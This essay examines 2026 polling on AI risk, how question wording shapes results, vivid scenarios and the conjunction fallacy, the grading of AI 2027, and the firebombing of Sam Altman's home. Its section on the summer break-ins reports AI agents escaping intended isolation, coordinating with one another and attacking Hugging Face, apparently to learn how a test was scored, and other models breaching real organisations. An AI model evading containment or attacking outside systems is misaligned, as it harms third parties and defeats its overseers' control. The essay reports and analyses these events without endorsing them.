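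The answers from the autumn of 2026 vary just as much. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, a third of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a Politico survey in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Concern is the easiest of these answers to give, because a person can be concerned about something very unlikely.

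The wording of even an open question can steer people's answers a little. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in a British survey to name three "things" likely to lead to extinction, while the Observatory asks for three "events". Unlike an asteroid strike, which is clearly an event, AI may seem more like a thing.

### How wording moves the results

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters conducted on 10 and 11 June, a month before the first of the summer's widely reported break-ins. The Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%, for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The Institute concludes that support holds when the wording changes, and a majority did favor oversight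 in every version. But the eight questions also described different policies, so the range reflects both the wording and real preferences between policies.

Its questions about data centres make a cleaner test, because the Institute offered voters a ban on local data centres in identical words against two different alternatives. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and by 38% when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's varied even more, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards, so both supporters and opponents of a ban could quote the survey accurately.

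The no-regulation option may have done badly partly because it made users solely responsible for illegal uses. The Institute also asked voters to agree or disagree that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed. Few people will object to an off switch if they aren't told of any drawbacks. The report also sometimes overstates support. According to one heading, every oversight measure tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but elsewhere the report gives 61% for government-led standards.

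The same problem appeared in 2023. YouGov found support of 58% to 61% for the pause demanded by the open letter, depending on the version of the question. In one version, it told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51% support. In another poll, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of respondents expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspected that this description had made people imagine something hostile. In its own survey, which also offered a finer scale of answers, 48% expected more good than harm.

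These comparisons aren't experiments, because different people answered at different times, but they show why a figure from one pollster can't serve as the baseline for another's. Support for a pause was 51% in Rethink Priorities' survey and 48% in Politico's in September 2026. This doesn't establish that three years of warnings and incidents had no effect, because Politico asked about pausing AI development to reduce risks rather than about a particular letter. That same month, Quinnipiac University Poll offered four answers on the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also describes a public that wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

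Pollsters also differ in how easily they let people say they don't know. In September, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC News poll a few weeks later, nearly everyone took a side, and 57% called AI bad for society, though Americans probably hadn't changed their minds that quickly.

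The wording of a question may even reverse the pattern by age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 or over. But in the ABC News poll, Americans under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. Perhaps older people find AI more alarming while younger people see more of its damage, but the polls also used different samples.

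### Support for regulation and the salience of AI

People can want AI regulated and still base their vote on other issues, such as food prices. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, gives the clearest measure of how much AI mattered to voters before the congressional elections. Registered voters rated 16 issues, and the table shows the share who called each one very important to their vote.

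| Issue | All voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (1st) | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Healthcare (3rd) | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| Immigration (5th) | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Abortion (9th) | 46% | 43% | 49% |
| Gun policy (10th) | 45% | 54% | 40% |
| AI (11th) | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| Environment and climate (13th) | 41% | 15% | 66% |

AI ranked only eleventh of the 16 issues, but it was practically level with guns and abortion, which Americans have fought over for decades. The rating overstates AI's priority, because people could call all 16 issues very important. If voters had to choose one, almost none might choose AI.

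A local grievance can also matter more than the general issue. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, while 8% like such leaders. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March poll in which 65% of Americans opposed any AI data centre in their community, mostly for the same practical reasons as local protesters. A candidate could therefore lose votes over data centres among people who have no opinion about AI's dangers.

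*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for AI's low salience. It reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, while a control group read none. The pessimistic statement, about lost jobs and worse working conditions, raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

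Getting people to act was harder. Nearly 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. The statements also tended to bring opinions closer together, because each had more effect on people who started with the opposite view. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters and so have little to gain from this one.

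Their explanation may already be out of date in the United States. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. The parties still agreed on many remedies, at least in June, when 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Politicians might now find it easier to divide voters over how frightening AI is than over what to do about it.

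### The break-ins and the warnings of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

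On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The warnings began soon afterwards, in early September, when an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, fearing that AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Politico's poll began the next day.

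### What would each explanation predict?

If events move opinion by themselves, concern should rise once people hear about a break-in, whatever anyone says it means. Concern about hacking, the danger the break-in demonstrated, should rise most, and the increase should be about the same among liberals and conservatives. The September warnings, which described no new incident, should have added little concern.

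People may instead need a story to understand what an event means. Voters could see a break-in at a company few of them have heard of as a technical fault, a crime or the first sign of machines escaping control. If so, the July attack should have had little effect on fear of extinction until somebody connected the two. That fear should then have risen in September, mostly among people who trusted whoever made the connection.

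Only a few polls asked the same question before and after.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI named among three likely causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, after the summer of 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
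| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

The Reuters/Ipsos series is the only one with a result between the July attack and the September warnings. The three-point rise after August fits the story explanation, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of three points for the September poll alone. If the August poll was about as large, the margin on the change is roughly four points, so opinion may not have moved. The question was also about AI's effect on society in general, so someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

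Quinnipiac's result counts against a large effect from either the attack or the warnings, at least on what people expect in their own lives. The share expecting more harm than good had already risen by 11 points in the year before March 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a similar rise in a Bentley-Gallup poll, from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Bentley and Gallup published that poll in late July, so they probably did most or all of the interviews before people heard about the attack. Much of the public's hostility to AI therefore came before both the break-ins and the warnings. Worry about jobs is one likely reason. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* reports that in August 2025, 71% of Americans already worried that AI would permanently put too many people out of work.

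The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress, what it calls the "rogue AI summer", and media attention caused the ten-point rise it measured. But the figure was already climbing by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025. If the latest survey took place nine months later, that trend would have produced about 28%. The actual result was six points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about nine points. The Observatory calls the faster rate of increase more speculative.

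YouGov's figures are the best sign that interpretation matters, because liberals and conservatives lived through the same events. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and conservatives may have trusted him over Anthropic's staff. But the two surveys are three years apart, and liberals could also have become more worried because they distrust the government now in charge of AI. Politico's survey shows less of a divide. In it, 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

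How many people each message reached is another clue. Most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have changed their minds. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, though people exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

Most of the other striking figures have no earlier figures to compare them with. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said so. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. We would expect this if people had concluded from the attack mainly that AI can hack secure systems. But no poll asked these questions in June, and people might have given the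 same answers then.

An experiment could separate the two explanations better than any of these polls. Researchers could give one group a plain account of the Hugging Face attack, a second group the Anthropic warnings, a third both, and a fourth neither. If events are enough, the plain account alone should raise concern about extinction. If people need a story, most of the increase should appear only in the group that reads both. Such a test would probably need a less famous incident, because the attack is now so well known.

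### An ordinary security failure?

Sceptics read the same events differently. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the Hugging Face attack shows negligence. Millions of programmers use AI agents every day with few problems. He says OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many agents in a poorly secured environment because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will get far enough to win a navigation contest.

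Newport thinks belief in superintelligence helped cause the recklessness. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had similarly warned that belief in a race would make people reckless. He also mentions a commercial motive, since OpenAI was interested in selling shares to the public and might have wanted an impressive score. He expects more attacks of this kind if the companies carry on as they are, but not extinction. He thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough.

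Much of his argument depends on that last claim, which he mostly asserts without support. One reader objected that, within 2026, the best models had gone from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, to solving it. The near-perfect score depended on special software for managing the model's memory, but the same model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which is still a huge improvement. This makes confident statements about what these models will never do harder to defend, though a high score on one test doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. Another objection is that companies have to test agents for dangerous abilities because competitors and criminals will use such agents anyway. That justifies running the tests, but not running them with weak containment.

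A company can also be negligent with a system and then lose control of it, so the two descriptions are compatible. Newport and the Anthropic staff disagree mainly about what will happen next, which a poll about July can't resolve.

The public's answers fit Newport's account at least as well as they fit the warnings of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Although agents had attacked a real company two months earlier, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Newport wants outsiders to curb the laboratories, so believers in either his story or Hubinger's could tell a pollster that AI companies need stricter rules.

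## What can go wrong when a risk is told as a vivid story?

Newport and the Anthropic staff disagree about a future that nobody can check yet, so many people will side with whichever account sounds more convincing. That is a poor way to choose, because the details that make a story convincing usually make it less likely to come true.

### Why detail persuades

A claim that two things will both happen can't be more probable than either of them alone. Every future with both an earthquake and a flood is also a future with a flood:

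P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily a story produces this error. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

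Experts made the same mistake. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

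Different people saw each version, so the longer one may simply have told its readers about a route to the break that the others had not thought of. This suggests that stories can correct a failure of imagination. But people also break the rule when they see both options together. In a group of 115 students, 58% said that a man chosen at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the second detail was instead that a different man was over 55, only 29% of another group made the error. Detail is most persuasive when it seems to explain the outcome, as it does in a well-written scenario, where every event has a cause.

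### Ten steps or five routes

Suppose a story about AI catastrophe needs ten things to happen, each with a probability of 80%. Every step sounds likely, but the whole story has a probability of only about 11%:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

This assumes that the catastrophe needs all ten steps and that the steps are independent. In a real sequence, one step often makes the next more likely. For example, a company that has handed its research over to AI is more likely to miss a flaw in its next model. If each step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten happening is about 60%.

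The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this kind of calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had occurred:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Critics of the method point out that dividing a danger into enough steps, and slightly underestimating the probability of each, can make the danger look small.

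The other reply is that disaster may come by many routes. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 41%:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The assumption of independence matters just as much here. If all five routes depend on one condition, such as AI becoming able to deceive its makers, they may all succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 10%. If no two could happen together, the total would be 50%. Either total is only as reliable as the 10% estimate for each route, which someone has to justify.

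The two calculations are compatible. If five independent stories each have ten steps at 80%, each story has about an 11% chance of coming true, and the chance that at least one does is about 43%. A reader gripped by one story may think it far more likely than 11%. A sceptic who finds a flaw in it may dismiss the danger, even though the flaw doesn't affect the other four. Tversky and Kahneman also warned of this second problem: relying on scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A reassuring story in which companies notice a fault, governments respond and the repair works also requires every step to happen.

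### How accurate has AI 2027 been?

A scenario with dates at least lets people check it. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, says vague statements are more likely to be true. He still thinks it is useful to work out a specific future in detail, even if that future is unlikely.

In February 2026 he and Daniel Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

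| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

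The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. Weighting the 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which gave the lower figure. Progress on the length of programming task that AI can do reliably was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because their original graph contained an error, which to their credit they disclosed.

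Slower progress also moves the later dates. The scenario appeared in April 2025, and its rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months before that advance become about 32, so it would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move the start to mid-2028 and the finish to mid-2030. Their own forecasts had moved later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. However, one of the graders said in a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

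Other forecasters made similar errors. Respondents to one survey expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

The grades cover the scenario's easier predictions. It was fairly safe to predict that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Another prediction was vague, and one reader complained that the scenario never defined how often "frequently" updated models would change. No result from 2025 could test whether an advanced system will develop secret goals or kill anyone. A good record on revenue is a reason to trust Lifland and Kokotajlo on revenue, and perhaps on the pace of progress, but it is weak evidence that the story's ending is right.

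### Does a missed date cost credibility?

Forecasters use their correct dates as credentials, so it is fair for people to hold the missed ones against them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years and presents its accuracy as a reason to read the new scenario, though it admits that several dates were wrong. The post's subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", shows that the date was already uncertain when the scenario came out. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic looks forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 that nothing very frightening has happened.

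A forecaster who misses a date should lose some credibility. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that progress is fast, in which case superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance that progress is slow, in which case it has a 10% chance. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the reader should use Bayes' rule to lower the probability of fast progress from 40% to about 18%. The reader should then expect superintelligence later, but has learned almost nothing about whether it would be dangerous.

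The best evidence on how people react to false alarms comes from research on weather warnings. In an experiment reported in Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, probably because a system that rarely gives false alarms also misses more frosts. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

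The evidence from real disasters is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier evacuation that proved unnecessary had little influence on whether people left the next time.

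People hear weather warnings often and soon find out whether they were right. But an AI catastrophe would happen once, and a scenario's date may be years away. Nobody seems to have tested whether a missed AI date makes the public ignore later warnings. That would be a serious problem, because Price's low bar for giving a warning makes false alarms unavoidable. If a 1% chance of disaster justifies a warning, about 99 out of 100 such warnings will not be followed by a disaster.

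### Fear, and what to do with it

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, suggests that fear doesn't usually paralyse people, though critics of frightening stories often assume it does. They pooled experiments with more than 27,000 participants, mostly on health, and found that frightening messages had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages that also told people they could do something about the danger had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). The team found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

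Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok were less optimistic after a stricter analysis in 2013, which included only experiments that varied both how threatening the message was and how able people felt to respond. They found that more threatening messages changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about the threat.

In a 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus, some with gruesome details. The more frightening booklets made students keener on vaccination, but no more likely to get it. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and a request to plan when they would go. About 28% of them got the injection, compared with 3% of those who had only read about the danger. The map did not work without any frightening booklet, so students seem to have needed both a reason to get vaccinated and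 a plan for doing it.

Climate change is a closer comparison to superintelligence than tetanus is, because an injection protects a person from tetanus but no individual can remove the other two risks alone. In an experiment across 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) found that gloomy messages made people more willing to share information about the climate on social media, but reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

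Researchers have seldom measured whether stories of AI extinction make people hopeless, so the effect remains unclear. Ward's team asked people how much control they felt over AI risks, but only to explain the small advantage of single-victim stories. Helplessness and willingness to act can rise together, as they did in surveys around the broadcast of *The Day After*. Still, a story that presents extinction as almost certain, or the AI race as unstoppable, could make any petition or vote seem pointless.

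### The attack on Sam Altman's house

A more serious accusation is that talk of extinction encourages violence. At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards.

Federal prosecutors allege that a Texas man travelled to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). They say he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" (KIOS, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with*, 2026). Officials also say that the document threatened Altman and other AI executives, and that its writer said he should lead by example if he was going to advocate killing.

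In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender called him a kind person who had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and attributed his actions to a mental health crisis, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). The allegations had not gone to trial when the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

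People immediately told competing stories about the attack. The federal prosecutor called it domestic terrorism. The defence accused the authorities of turning a vandalism case into attempted murder to win a billionaire's support (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In a post described in SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), Altman suggested that a critical *New Yorker* profile might have played a part. He also wrote that fear of AI was justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

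The argument against extinction talk is that violence can look like self-defence to someone who believes a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone. Policy stories also tend to have villains, and *The Hunger Games* made participants in Jones and Paris's experiments more willing to justify violent rebellion. If the prosecutors' account is right, the suspect connected extinction with killing.

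But one case can't show how much talk of AI risk contributed to the attack. The suspect had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. The group told reporters that none explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as ambiguous (Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged with* notes that it is unclear what led him from online discussion to an attack. If he was psychotic, the stories around him may have influenced his choice of target without making him violent.

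Experiments can't settle this question either, because they would probably miss a harm that is real but very rare. Suppose a message reaches 100 million people and drives one in 20 million to violence. It would produce five attackers, but an experiment with 10,000 participants would have only about a one in 2,000 chance of including one such person.

Campaigners reply that an honest warning is not incitement, and American law supports them. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A forecast of extinction does not come close to meeting that standard. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI both condemned the attack, and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation" about AI. Altman, the victim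 of the attack, had himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a rule against such warnings would have applied to him too.

The reply is right about blame, but speakers can be careless without inciting anyone. Killing one executive would not stop an industry with several competing laboratories, and people who warn of extinction should say so plainly. They can also criticise companies without presenting individuals as murderers, and suggest lawful ways to act. They can do all this without understating how serious they think the danger is.

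### Is it fair to persuade people with a story?

The main objection to persuading people with stories is that emotion can bypass judgement. Green and Brock's most absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes, and strong feelings can make people insensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. Someone who reacts to extinction as those people did to the shock would worry about a small risk almost as much as a large one.

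The best argument for stories is that people also neglect dangers they can't picture. *On AI Doom* gives the example of Covid-19. In 2019 America's emergency stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 masks, though experts estimated that a serious outbreak would require 3.5 billion. Statistics alone evidently hadn't persuaded officials to prepare. No politician had lived through such a pandemic, but officials remembered the anthrax attacks of 2001 and asked for money mainly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines.

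The example is weaker than it looks, because imagining a danger may be necessary to prepare for it but isn't enough. From January to August 2019, American officials rehearsed almost the same disaster in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, about a respiratory virus that spread from China. They found many of the right problems, but hardly any had been solved when Covid-19 arrived.

Avoiding stories would not make persuasion neutral, since a bare number also frames the risk, and someone who feels nothing on hearing that everyone might die has arguably not understood the claim. Tversky and Kahneman warned about scenarios but thought them useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, which seems a sensible limit. A writer can fairly use a story to show what a loss of control might look like,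 or which decisions would matter, but needs separate evidence for how likely that loss is.

*AI 2027* has several safeguards of this kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it as "highly uncertain", published the forecasts behind it and wrote two endings. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios and later graded their predictions in public. These measures help careful readers, but people who know only the title will remember the date without the uncertainty.

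Writers could also state a probability for the whole story beside a probability for the wider danger, so that readers don't confuse the two. They could ask readers to think in frequencies, such as how many of 100 possible futures would include each event, since Tversky and Kahneman found that this makes the conjunction fallacy much less common. And they could test the effect of the story by giving some readers the full scenario and others only the forecasts. If the first group were much more certain of catastrophe, the extra certainty would have come from the storytelling.
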